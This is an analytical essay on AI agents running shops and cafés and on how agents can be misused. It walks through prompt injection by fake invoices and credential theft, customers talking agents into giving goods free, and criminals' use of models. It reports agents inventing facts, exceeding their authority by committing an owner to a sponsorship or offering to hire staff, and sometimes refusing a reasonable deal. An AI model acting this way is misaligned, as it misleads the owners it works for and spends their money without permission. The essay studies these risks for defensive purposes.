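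Luna estimated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent and one clerk for eight hours cost about $430, so $500 would be enough only if it meant gross profit, not sales. When a clerk spoke to IEEE Spectrum about an hour into a shift, two customers had come in and neither had bought anything.

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. The shop does bring the company publicity, which makes the sales figures harder to interpret because some visitors come to see the AI and would not otherwise shop there. A new boutique with a human manager might also have lost money, and nobody ran one for comparison.

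### The Stockholm café

Mona, the agent in Andon Labs' Stockholm café, first ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Petersson said it lost "6K" in a few months but did not give the currency. His chart left out fixed costs, which for a café normally include rent, so the full loss was presumably larger. Distill Intelligence, a news aggregator, gives an undated sales figure of 44,000 Swedish kronor and mentions an event on which Mona lost money in return for publicity.

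Andon Labs then replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5. After about a month the café seemed to be doing better, though it hadn't recovered its earlier losses. Petersson warned against reading much into the change, because Gemini had managed the café during the launch, when newspaper coverage brought in unusual customers, and GPT-5.5 had taken over a quieter business.

### Memory, judgement and compliance

Some of the failures in these shops happened because the agent forgot things. In August 2026 Luna dismissed a clerk who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten a policy it had written itself and needed a reminder before the dismissal. Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the shop floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. An agent that kept a note of the clerk's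 answer wouldn't need to ask again.

An agent can also have all the relevant information and still draw the wrong conclusion. When Andon Labs asked GPT to justify the café's opening hours, it concluded from past sales that the hours were ideal because there were no sales outside them, even though the café had never opened at any other time. Luna ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale in the shop. Luna's mistakes with the staff rota also closed the shop for several days. In another real-world trial by Andon Labs, AI radio stations spent any money they received on new songs straight away, and Petersson saw no sign of longer-term planning.

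Compliance failures occur when an agent gives in to a customer. Gemini agreed to a café visitor's request for a 99 percent discount, which was partly why Andon Labs replaced the model. GPT has been much harder to manipulate but sometimes refuses too much. It turned down an influencer who offered to promote the café to 17,000 followers in return for something free. Petersson thought the offer was a good deal, although nobody knows whether it would have brought in customers.

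Models differ a great deal in how often they comply with requests they should refuse. On an AI radio station, Gemini once agreed to play a song closely associated with Nazi marches. Andon Labs copied the station, with its full history, into a simulation and repeated the request 25 times for each of several models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90 percent of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. An owner may therefore avoid some of these failures by choosing another model.

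Many real failures have mixed causes. Claudius sold metal cubes below cost because it was trying to satisfy customers and hadn't checked the price. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for a discount code, it announced an end to the codes, but it was offering them again within days. It may have forgotten the decision or given in to new requests.

Invented details such as the payment account don't fit any of these categories. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports that Luna told callers it had ordered tea from a particular supplier, although the shop didn't sell tea. Luna also listed tea among the shop's products in an interview with Sherwood News, so either the shop's range had changed or Luna repeated the false claim.

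These failures need different remedies. Better records helped Claudius with costs and customers, and a required price check made its quotes more realistic. Neither remedy would have led the café's agent to try opening an hour earlier, because it would first have had to notice that its sales records couldn't show whether doing so would increase sales.

### How much people still did

None of the real businesses ran entirely without people. The agents made many of the daily decisions but relied on people for physical work, legal standing and help when things went wrong.

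| Trial | What the agent decided | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Stock, prices, discounts | Restocked the fridge and acted as wholesaler |
| Project Vend, phase two | Stock, prices, merchandise | Checked purchases, delivered goods, undid bad deals |
| Andon Market | Stock, prices, hiring, rotas, contractors | Signed the lease, got permits, employed the clerks, ran the floor |
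| Stockholm café | Hiring, discounts, the case for its opening hours | Worked as baristas, chose and replaced the model |

Leaving shelf-stacking to people doesn't count heavily against the agents, since a human manager may do the same. Who holds legal and financial control matters more. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic withheld access to a payment interface so that Claudius had to check with a person before it bought anything. Luna chose its clerks, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and, as Fortune reported, guarantees their pay. If Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs handle the wages.

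Fortune also describes Petersson as claiming that there are zero human "decision-makers". He told the engineers that Andon Labs doesn't touch the café. That may be true of day-to-day trading, but Andon Labs replaced the café's manager after deciding it was performing badly, and this is among the most important decisions an owner can make. In Project Vend, the overseers had to take back control after Claudius announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive.

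The dispute over Andon Market is about smaller decisions. The SFGate reporter wrote that people still had to approve anything Luna decided, but the shop, in a post written in Luna's voice, claimed much more independence for it. Felix, a clerk, gave IEEE Spectrum an account somewhere in between, saying it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended, but he calls it a "decent manager" and likes its flexibility about time off. His common sense presumably prevents some mistakes that never appear in the record of Luna's decisions.

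### Do the simulated gains carry over?

Petersson describes rapid improvement over the past two years. He said the office vending machines didn't really work at first but more or less worked six months later. Running them eventually became too easy, so Andon Labs moved on to a café. Anthropic's results support his account. With newer models and a better scaffold, Claudius went from losing money to mostly making it, and the gain showed up in real sales as well as in a simulation.

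Claude models have led Vending-Bench 2, while a Claude-run shop, Andon Market, has lost tens of thousands of dollars, but the two results are less comparable than they look. Spider's Web identified the model at Andon Market as Sonnet 4.6, not the record-setting Opus 5, and a boutique paying $7,500 a month in rent is a harder business to run than a vending machine with a $2 daily fee. Opus 5 might have lost less at the shop, though it might also have made stocking mistakes of its own.

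The simulations leave out some of the decisions that caused trouble in the real shops. An agent running a vending machine doesn't have to set opening hours, schedule staff or choose a style. In Vending-Bench the agent has to discover which snacks sell, but Andon Labs has already decided that the business will be a vending machine. Luna had to decide what sort of shop Union Street needed, and the shop it chose has so far attracted more reporters than shoppers.

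Gains in simulation seem to have carried over fairly well to simple vending, at least when customers were friendly and people checked the purchases. For shops and cafés, the evidence is too thin to show whether the gap is closing or will persist. The change of model in Stockholm came closest to a direct test, but the launch publicity spoiled it.

In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for people who want its agents to run their companies on Pion, the platform it uses to run its own businesses. A trial of twenty ordinary cafés, some managed by humans and some by agents, would be much more informative than a trial of one famous café, if the owners published their losses too.

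## Whether breadth of capability multiplies misuse

The agents in these trials worked for honest owners, but a dishonest owner could use the same abilities. A common argument against the everything machine is that its breadth makes it easier to misuse than a collection of separate tools. The argument has four premises:

1. Many harmful projects need several different skills.
2. A missing skill stops many people who would otherwise try.
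3. A general agent supplies the missing skills and joins them up.
4. Nobody can list every harmful combination of skills in advance.

If all four are true, a general agent would let many more people commit serious crimes, and its developer couldn't prevent this by blocking a list of known dangers.

Suppose a swindler wants to open a fake version of the lamp shop that takes payments but never delivers. He needs a convincing website, advertisements, emails that keep customers waiting, bookkeeping to track what he has taken, and a payment account that won't lead the police to him. If he fails at any of these, he will probably earn little or get caught quickly. Breaking into a company's network or making a biological weapon also takes several steps that require different skills.

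However, many common harms need only one capability. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) discusses fake sexual images of real people. Once somebody has adapted an image generator to make them, people with no technical skill can use it, and many image generators run on an ordinary phone or laptop. An image generator is a fairly narrow tool, and adding other capabilities, such as bookkeeping, would not make this harm easier.

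### Whether a missing skill stops people

Some of the best evidence comes from a laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Of the 76 participants who had the internet but no AI, only five completed the three core tasks in eight weeks, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory.

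A lack of skill did stop most of these people, but a real offender might keep trying for longer than eight weeks, pay for lessons, or choose an easier crime. A swindler who can't build a website can still use a second-hand site to advertise one lamp that he doesn't own. An agent that built the website for him would make his fraud bigger without adding to the number of swindlers.

It is also hard to predict which skill will stop people. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to struggle with cell culture (keeping living cells healthy and uncontaminated) because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Copying and assembling DNA, and then producing the virus, were much harder than the experts had thought.

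### Counting combinations

Some arithmetic supports the idea that breadth multiplies misuse, because the number of combinations of capabilities grows much faster than the number of capabilities. A system with 10 capabilities has 45 possible pairs and 120 triples, while a system with 20 has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

But the number of combinations doesn't measure expected harm, which depends on how many people attempt misuse, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do when they succeed. Most pairs, such as translating into Swedish and forecasting demand for cola, are of no special use to a criminal. A single dangerous capability could do more damage than all 45 pairs in a harmless system.

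The count also depends on how finely the list divides capabilities. If writing emails and writing letters count as two capabilities instead of one, a system with 10 capabilities becomes one with 11 and gains 10 pairs, although the system hasn't changed. Useful combinations grow at the same rate as harmful ones, and they are often the same, since honest and dishonest shopkeepers both need a website and advertisements.

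### The bottleneck model

Counting the people who could complete a project is more useful. Suppose a project needs five skills, 20 percent of would-be offenders have each one, and having one skill does not change the odds of having another. Then 0.2⁵, or 0.032 percent, would have all five, so only 32 out of 100,000 would-be offenders could complete the project alone.

Now suppose an agent supplies four of the five skills. Anyone with the fifth can go ahead, so the number of potential offenders rises from 32 to 20,000, a factor of 625. If the agent succeeds at each of its four jobs only 90 percent of the time, all four will work in about 66 percent of cases, which leaves about 13,100 successful offenders and lowers the factor to about 410.

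In this model, breadth multiplies misuse. An agent that supplied one skill perfectly would raise the number from 32 to 160, and each further skill would multiply it by five. But general-purpose systems can do well on difficult professional exams while failing at some basic tasks. If the agent succeeded 99 percent of the time at three of the four skills but only 10 percent of the time at the fourth, it would multiply the number by about 61, compared with 625 if it were perfect at all four.

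The other assumptions matter even more. This table shows what happens to the same 100,000 people when one of them changes.

| Assumption | Succeed without the agent | Succeed with the agent | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills are independent and the agent is perfect | 32 | 20,000 | 625 |
| The agent succeeds at each job 90 percent of the time | 32 | 13,100 | 410 |
| Skills cluster in a trained tenth of the group | 5,900 | 20,000 | 3.4 |
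| Offenders can find an accomplice for half of their missing skills | 7,800 | 60,000 | 7.7 |
| Only one person in 10,000 has the fifth skill | 0.016 | 10 | 625 |

Skills tend to cluster. Someone who can assemble DNA can probably also culture cells, because people often learn both in the same training. In the third row, a tenth of the offenders are trained and have a 90 percent chance of having each skill, while the rest have about a 12 percent chance. Overall, 20 percent of offenders still have any given skill, but about 5,900 now have all five. About 30 percent of those with the fifth skill could therefore have done the project without the agent, compared with 0.16 percent when skills are independent.

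Offenders can also hire accomplices. If a person can find help with half the skills he lacks, his chance of covering each skill rises from 20 to 60 percent. The agent then makes a proportionally smaller difference, but the total is higher because an accomplice can also supply the fifth skill. Accomplices want a share of the money and may talk to the police, so an agent could appeal to a criminal even if it added no skill that he couldn't hire.

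The last row of the table shows the case where the agent can't supply the fifth skill and few people have it. For the fake shop, an agent could plausibly handle the website, advertisements, emails and bookkeeping, but the swindler would still need the payment account. If only one person in 10,000 could get one, the agent would still multiply the number of capable swindlers by 625, but there would be only 10 of them. Ten more people would be an emergency if they could make a dangerous virus, though ten more fake lamp shops would be only a nuisance.

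The model also includes only the number of offenders, not how much each one does. A swindler working alone might reassure a few dozen angry customers a day, but an agent could write to thousands. The harm could therefore rise a good deal even if no new swindlers appeared.

### How much skill AI supplies

AI can give novices a lot of help on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The groups were small, with 10 people on the written questions and 47 on the programming tasks.

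The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that experts averaged 22 percent on a virology troubleshooting test, novices with models 28 percent, and the latest models alone between 55 and 61 percent. The novices seem to have been poor at using the models to their full ability. An agent that works through a task by itself might therefore help an offender more than a chatbot that only answers questions.

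Physical laboratory work is harder to hand over. In the Cambridge trial, Hong and colleagues gave the other 77 participants internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Four people in this group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without it.

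The AI group did better at some of the work. In cell culture, they finished about six days sooner, and 68.8 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group. They also did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

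Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

Even so, the results imply a much smaller effect than the bottleneck model's factor of 625. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 for each of four skills, the combined factor would be about 4. Using the top of the plausible range for each skill would give about 47. The gains may not multiply at all, since the estimate for completing all three core tasks was 1.32, no higher than for a single task. Both estimates are too uncertain to settle the matter.

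The trial took place between June and August 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. In a new analysis of the participants' conversations, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). In one example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to assemble them, while a 2026 model gets both right.

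Better answers would not have helped novices much if they had failed only because they lacked practical experience. But if bad advice was also to blame, a repeat of the trial with current models might find a larger effect, so the 2025 result offers little reassurance about agents in late 2026.

Some laboratory skills are still hard for the newest agents. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, gave agents the information available at the time and asked them what to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed they had the necessary knowledge.

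A trained biologist could give such a hint, but a novice probably couldn't. If other laboratory work is similar, agents will help people with some training more than beginners. Agents would create fewer new offenders than the bottleneck model implies, though they could make existing offenders faster. The test is small, and each agent attempted each task only once.

Working scientists seem to have had a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Nearly all the work of running the swindler's fake shop takes place on a computer, so an agent's ability to supply missing skills is a more immediate concern for fraud than for biological weapons.

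### Joining the skills up

A general agent is also supposed to combine the skills into one project. With separate tools, the swindler has to work out the order of the steps, carry information from one tool to the next and notice when something has gone wrong, which also takes skill he may not have.

The Cambridge trial gives little indication of how much an agent would help with a whole project. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks, so participants didn't have to buy anything, set up a laboratory or carry one result through to a finished project. The models also gave advice to people who did the work, whereas an agent would do some of the work itself.

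The business tests are more informative. The leading agent on AutomationBench completed 94 percent of its objectives but lost marks for breaking rules. A swindler wouldn't mind the broken rules, so the 94 percent reflects the agent's usefulness to him better than its final score does.

Agents have more difficulty with longer projects. The agents that ran real shops forgot their own policies and invented facts, and people had to step in. A swindler could also step in to correct his agent, and a fake shop only needs to last until customers start reporting it to their banks. A project that takes months and fails completely after one mistake would be much harder for an agent.

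Offenders can also combine separate tools themselves. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can misuse several models together even when each one is safe on its own. Replacing a general agent with several narrow ones would therefore not remove the danger, but offenders would have to do more of the work.

### Dangerous narrow tools

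Serious misuse doesn't require breadth either. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a drug discovery program. The program designed new molecules and scored them, rewarding useful biological effects and penalizing predicted toxicity. For a conference on the security risks of new technology, the researchers changed the score to reward toxicity.

In less than six hours, the program produced 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold, according to Ekins's presentation *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, which reproduces the opening of the 2022 paper. They included known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the researchers needed only a 2015 Mac, open-source data and a little programming.

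This is a clear case of dual use, where the same technology can be used for good or harm. A program that can recognise poisons to avoid them can also look for them. The program was already about as narrow as a useful tool could be, so limiting it to one task would not have helped.

However, the researchers didn't make the new molecules, and toxicity predictions can be wrong. Anyone who wanted to turn the results into a weapon would still need the chemistry skills, equipment and ingredients. In the bottleneck model, the program supplied one rare skill but not the others.

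A general agent could make such a program more dangerous by helping with those other skills. Agents can already operate specialised scientific software for people who don't know how to use it. Many of these narrow tools have few safeguards of their own. In a survey of 375 AI tools for biology, only 3 percent had any. A policy that restricted only general agents would therefore miss part of the risk.

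### Risk added over existing tools

An agent that explains how to register a web address gives a swindler nothing that a search engine wouldn't. Kapoor and colleagues argue that an assessment should count only marginal risk, which is the risk a new technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. They were writing about open models, which anyone can download and run, but the same reasoning applies to breadth of capability.

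Kapoor and colleagues propose a method with six steps. An assessor describes the threat and the people behind it, estimates the existing risk, and judges the strength of existing defences. The assessor then examines the evidence that the new technology adds to the risk, considers how easy it would be to defend against the addition, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six did not cover every step.

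For the fake shop, the agent's ability to build a website adds little risk, because easy website builders already exist. Its ability to answer thousands of customers adds more, since the swindler would otherwise have to pay people to do it. The agent does little to improve his chance of getting a payment account if the bank checks his identity properly. Calling agents "dangerous" or "safe" overall would hide these differences.

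Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added considerable risk of fake intimate images, because the models made such images much easier to produce and there was no good defence. They thought the added risk was low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones to find the flaws first.

The second judgement dates from February 2024 and needs revisiting. AI systems have since become much better at finding software flaws. In one later competition, a system found 77 percent of the flaws that organisers had planted in real software. Criminals now use general-purpose models in actual attacks, but defenders have the better systems too, so the added risk could have risen or fallen.

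A developer that compares each new agent only with the previous one can also underestimate a growing risk. If each release adds 10 percent to the risk, every release would seem acceptable, but after ten the risk would be 2.6 times its starting level. The developer should also compare each new agent with what people could do before general agents existed.

### What defenders gain

The bottleneck model also applies to defenders. A small shop usually can't afford a security specialist, a lawyer and a fraud investigator. A general agent with some of their skills could check a suspicious invoice, trace the company behind it and write to the bank. The shop might gain as much from the agent's breadth as the swindler does.

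But as Kapoor and colleagues point out, an attacker needs to find only one usable flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Defenders do have better access to their own systems. The low rating for flaw-finding software also assumed that defenders would keep access to the best tools and spend money on using them, which a large bank will probably do but a lamp shop may not.

Some victims gain almost nothing from having their own agent. A person whose fake intimate pictures are circulating online can ask an agent to write removal requests, but the harm has already happened. Better tools for defenders therefore help much more with security flaws than with fake images.

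### Listing the harmful combinations

A system with 10 capabilities has 1,013 combinations of two or more, which a patient team could check one by one. A system with 30 has more than a billion. A general agent's abilities also aren't neatly listed, so the premise that nobody can write down every harmful combination is almost certainly true.

Even a complete list would not separate good uses from bad ones. The fake shop's email telling a customer that her lamp will be a week late could match, word for word, an honest shop's email about a real delay. The harm lies in the swindler's plan, which the agent may not know about. A developer who blocked such emails would make the agent useless to honest shops.

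But the premise also applies to narrow tools. The drug-discovery researchers had spent decades using computers to improve health, yet the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us", as they wrote in the paper that Ekins reproduces. The danger they had overlooked required a single change to a program with one purpose. Breadth makes surprises more likely, but whether anyone can properly test a system with no stated task is a separate question.

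Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't deal with "unknown unknowns", the risks nobody has thought of yet. But people can often guard against a crime without having predicted it. Fake shops, charities and landlords all need somewhere to receive money, so a bank that checks who is opening an account will make all three frauds harder, even if its staff have never heard of the particular scheme. Similarly, companies that sell made-to-order DNA can screen their orders without knowing what each dangerous customer has in mind.

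In the bottleneck model, such checks make the fifth skill rarer. If a perfect agent supplies the other four, the number of people who can complete the project depends only on how many have the fifth. A check that reduced the share of would-be offenders with that skill from 20 percent to 2 percent would cut the number who could succeed from 20,000 to 2,000, without any change to the agent.

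## Misuse by owners, customers and outside attackers

An agent that runs a business takes instructions from its owner, requests from customers and suppliers, and information from the emails and web pages it reads. Harmful instructions can arrive by any of these routes. An owner may tell the agent to cheat customers, or a customer may talk it into giving away stock. An outside attacker may use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something like an email so that the agent follows them as if its owner had written them.

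Who gives the harmful instruction largely determines who will try to stop the harm. When an owner orders an agent to cheat customers, the offender also sets the agent's permissions, so limits have to come from someone else, such as a bank, the police or the company that supplies the model. When a customer or an attacker misuses the agent, the owner usually loses money first and so has a reason to pay for protection.

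The line between customers and attackers is less obvious, because a supplier could be either. A supplier who lies about the going price of lamps is bargaining dishonestly, and the agent makes a bad decision about an offer it was allowed to accept. If he instead hides an instruction in an invoice, he is an attacker, because he wants the agent to mistake his text for an order from its owner.

### Owners

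Much of what we know about misuse by owners comes from Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports on accounts they have banned. The companies choose which cases to publish, and they see little of what happens outside their own services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. The reports are therefore good evidence of what criminals have tried but weak evidence of how often they try it.

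The table shows how people and models divided the work in five cases. The first two come from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), and the dating-app and trade cases come from its 2026 report. The Cambodian case comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

| Case | What the model did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Data extortion | Broke into networks, chose data to steal, set ransoms, wrote the demands | Set the aim, supplied methods and a cover story |
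| Fraudulent remote jobs | Invented career histories, helped with interviews, did much of the coding | Posed as the employees |
| Dating apps | Helped build the apps, wrote messages for thousands of invented people | Made video calls, followed users on social media |
| Cambodian scams | Wrote and translated messages, forged documents, kept staff records | Dealt with victims and took their money |
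| Evasion of trade controls | Found suppliers, wrote tenders and emails, compared prices | Won contracts, reported to a director |

#### Customer service and fraud on customers

Honest customer service and customer fraud both require answering many people patiently and convincingly. A China-based studio used Claude to pose as people on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 fake personas chatting with at least 25,000 real people, who had to buy coins to continue beyond a quota. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in that time. If a paid writer could send 500 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 340 writers to send that many.

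The studio still needed some people, so it hired gig workers and mixed them in with the invented profiles, about one worker for every three invented profiles. The workers made live video calls and followed users on social media, which helped the rest of the app look genuine.

Another company's model suggested replies for the workers, and an image model made profile pictures, so the studio ran a large deception without giving one everything machine the whole job. Criminals often combine tools in this way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they use AI alongside websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models for different stages.

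The Cambodian network relied more on human labour, with people running the scams and using ChatGPT to help with the wording. It ran romance, investment and gambling scams, and some of its members impersonated police officers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026) describes how the scammers made contact, worked on the victim's emotions and then asked for money. OpenAI estimates from the scammers' messages that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, though it couldn't verify the losses.

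The dating apps reached far more people than the Cambodian network, and automation is a plausible reason. But the two businesses differed in many other ways, and a user who buys a few coins loses much less than one who hands over their savings.

#### Bookkeeping and false accounts

None of these cases involved a company falsifying its accounts to deceive a bank or tax office, but some came close. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Poipet Scam Network Using ChatGPT Across Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026), the Cambodian network faked confirmations of stock purchases so that victims would think they owned real investments.

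It also used ChatGPT to record its workers' debts, fines, salary deductions and visa overstays. Some conversations mentioned detention and attempts to escape, which suggests the network was holding some of its workers against their will. The records may have helped it do so, though many of them would be ordinary in a payroll office.

In the extortion case, a criminal used Claude to attack at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and threatened to publish their data. Claude read the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, much as a lender's analyst works out how much a company can afford to borrow. The demands generally ran from $75,000 to $500,000.

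A dishonest owner could also have an agent falsify the books. Suppose the owner of the lamp shop wants a bank loan and tells the agent to record 200 sales that never happened. The agent could write matching orders, invoices and delivery notes in a few minutes. A human bookkeeper might refuse, or report the owner. The lender could still catch the fraud by asking for records the agent doesn't write, such as statements from the shop's own bank.

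#### Logistics and evasion of trade controls

The trade case looks most like an ordinary business. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find foreign goods with both civilian and military uses, likely for customers in the Russian government and defence industry. Claude looked for intermediaries in other countries and drafted requests for quotes that concealed the final user. It also helped write briefings to the manager's director that openly described the plan as a way around European trade controls.

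The manager connected Claude to software that could operate a web browser and used it to run the back office. The system collected prices for about 40 items per tender, merged the spreadsheets and updated the project records. Anthropic says this fully automated work that would have kept a procurement clerk busy. An honest owner comparing lamp suppliers would want an agent to do much the same work.

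Anthropic found this kind of misuse hard to detect because each request looked mundane. The dating apps were also hard to detect because their instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed how the business made money. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness, but stayed in character.

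In another case, an Iranian group asked Claude for help with malicious software. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less reliable when the group split the project into small, harmless-looking jobs. Businesses normally divide work this way, so a provider that screens requests one at a time will miss a good deal of misuse by owners.

#### Earning money for a harmful cause

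An owner can also use an agent to do honest-looking work and spend the proceeds on something harmful. North Korean operatives used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies. About 61 percent of their use was for programming the visible parts of websites and apps, 26 percent for other programming and 10 percent for preparing for interviews. About 80 percent of their use was consistent with already having a job.

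The scheme is older than language models. Anthropic (2025) says North Korea used to train workers for years, which limited how many it could send, but that people who can't write basic code unaided now pass technical interviews. This fits the bottleneck model, because AI supplies a skill that used to be scarce. The FBI estimates that such jobs earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year for North Korea's weapons programmes, though that total includes workers who don't need Claude.

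Anthropic raised a related concern about its own vending experiment, suggesting that agents able to manage a business could soon help "threat actors wanting to make money to finance their activities". A business run for this purpose could sell real goods at fair prices, so neither its customers nor the model's supplier would see anything wrong.

The shops and cafés in the public trials have so far earned too little to finance anything. A group that wanted money would earn more by using agents for contract programming, which the North Koreans already do with ordinary AI assistance. That could change if agents learn to run shops profitably, because one group could then open many shops without hiring managers.

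### Customers and suppliers

After Anthropic's employees tired of trying to trick its shop agent, Claudius, the company set the agent up in the Wall Street Journal newsroom, where Anthropic had no control over what people would try. The reporters tested the set-ups from both phases of Project Vend and talked Claudius into giving them goods for free.

Anthropic had not added special defences against manipulation, so a business that took more care might do better. But the improvements that made the shop profitable had mostly helped it deal with honest customers. Knowing what an item cost, for example, doesn't protect an agent from a customer who persuades it that the item should be free.

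Anthropic's employees had already found that the improved Claudius accepted too much of what they told it. One claimed that an entire department had voted for a particular name for the AI chief executive, and Claudius treated this as true without evidence. When another reported seeing people take goods without paying, Claudius tried to recruit that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price.

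Claude's training as a helpful assistant may explain the generosity, but the vote and the reported thefts show that Claudius also acted on claims it had not checked.

Suppliers and other business contacts can also take advantage of an agent, sometimes without meaning any harm. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, describes how Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a small start-up, asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and, against Heyneman's instructions, agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship. Heyneman couldn't pay, and he eventually spent nearly €4,000 just to attend.

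Nothing in the article suggests that the businessman tried to trick the agent. But sellers routinely try to get buyers to spend more, and a dishonest seller could exploit an agent that ignores its owner's budget. An agent that negotiates for a business therefore has to resist ordinary sales talk as well as fraud.

People have always tried to talk shop assistants into discounts. Asking for one isn't a crime, although lying to get one may be. Such attempts can succeed more often with an agent. A customer who fails with one clerk will probably be too embarrassed to try twenty more stories, but he may be willing to try them on a machine. If a chain uses the same agent in all its shops, a story that works in one will probably work in the others until somebody notices.

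### Outside attackers

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives both its owner's instructions and the contents of an incoming email as text. The scaffold can label which is which, but the model still has to judge which parts to obey. It usually judges correctly, but an attacker looks for wording that causes a mistake.

Suppose a stranger emails the lamp shop an invoice with an instruction to send all future payments for lamps to a new bank account. The agent should treat the instruction as something the stranger wrote and check with the supplier. If it follows the instruction instead, the next $840 for lamps goes to the stranger.

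Computer security has an older name for this problem, the "confused deputy". The deputy is a program with legitimate authority, and it is confused when an outsider gets it to use that authority on his behalf. A stranger who can't access the shop's bank account can use the agent to make a payment from it. The bank sees the correct login and a payment of the usual size, so it has little reason to suspect theft.

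The danger depends on what else the agent can do. If it reads outside mail but can't see private records or send anything, a successful injection might produce only a misleading summary for the owner. If the agent can also see customer records and send emails, it could send those records to the attacker, and if it can make payments, it could also send the attacker money.

These abilities also make one another more dangerous. If the agent can read the ledger, an attacker who gets it to reveal which supplier the shop owes, and how much, can write a much more convincing fake invoice. An agent that runs a whole business needs to read suppliers' emails, look up customers' orders and pay bills, so it will have all of these abilities unless its owner separates them.

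Anthropic's 2026 report describes a theft by prompt injection. A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel-booking platforms planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which caused it to reveal the credentials it held. These included keys that gave access to several companies' AI models at the vendor's expense. The criminal immediately used the stolen keys for further attacks. He also wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

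A business that uses an agent has AI keys, which give thieves something new to steal. Thieves can sell the keys or use them to run their own attacks, while the owner pays the bill and the activity appears to come from the owner's business. In spring 2026, one political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

The risk to a business depends on the number of attempts as well as the chance that each one works. Suppose each injection attempt has a 1 in 200 chance of success. If the attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts, and about a 92 percent chance in 500. A shop that reads every email it receives can't easily limit how often strangers try.

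The attempts are unlikely to be independent, though. An email that fails against a model once will often fail again, so sending 200 copies helps the attacker less than 200 independent attempts would. But an email that works against one shop may also work against others that use the same model and similar software. The Russian-speaking criminal took advantage of this by finding one method that worked and trying it, with small changes, on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

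### Whether the crimes are new

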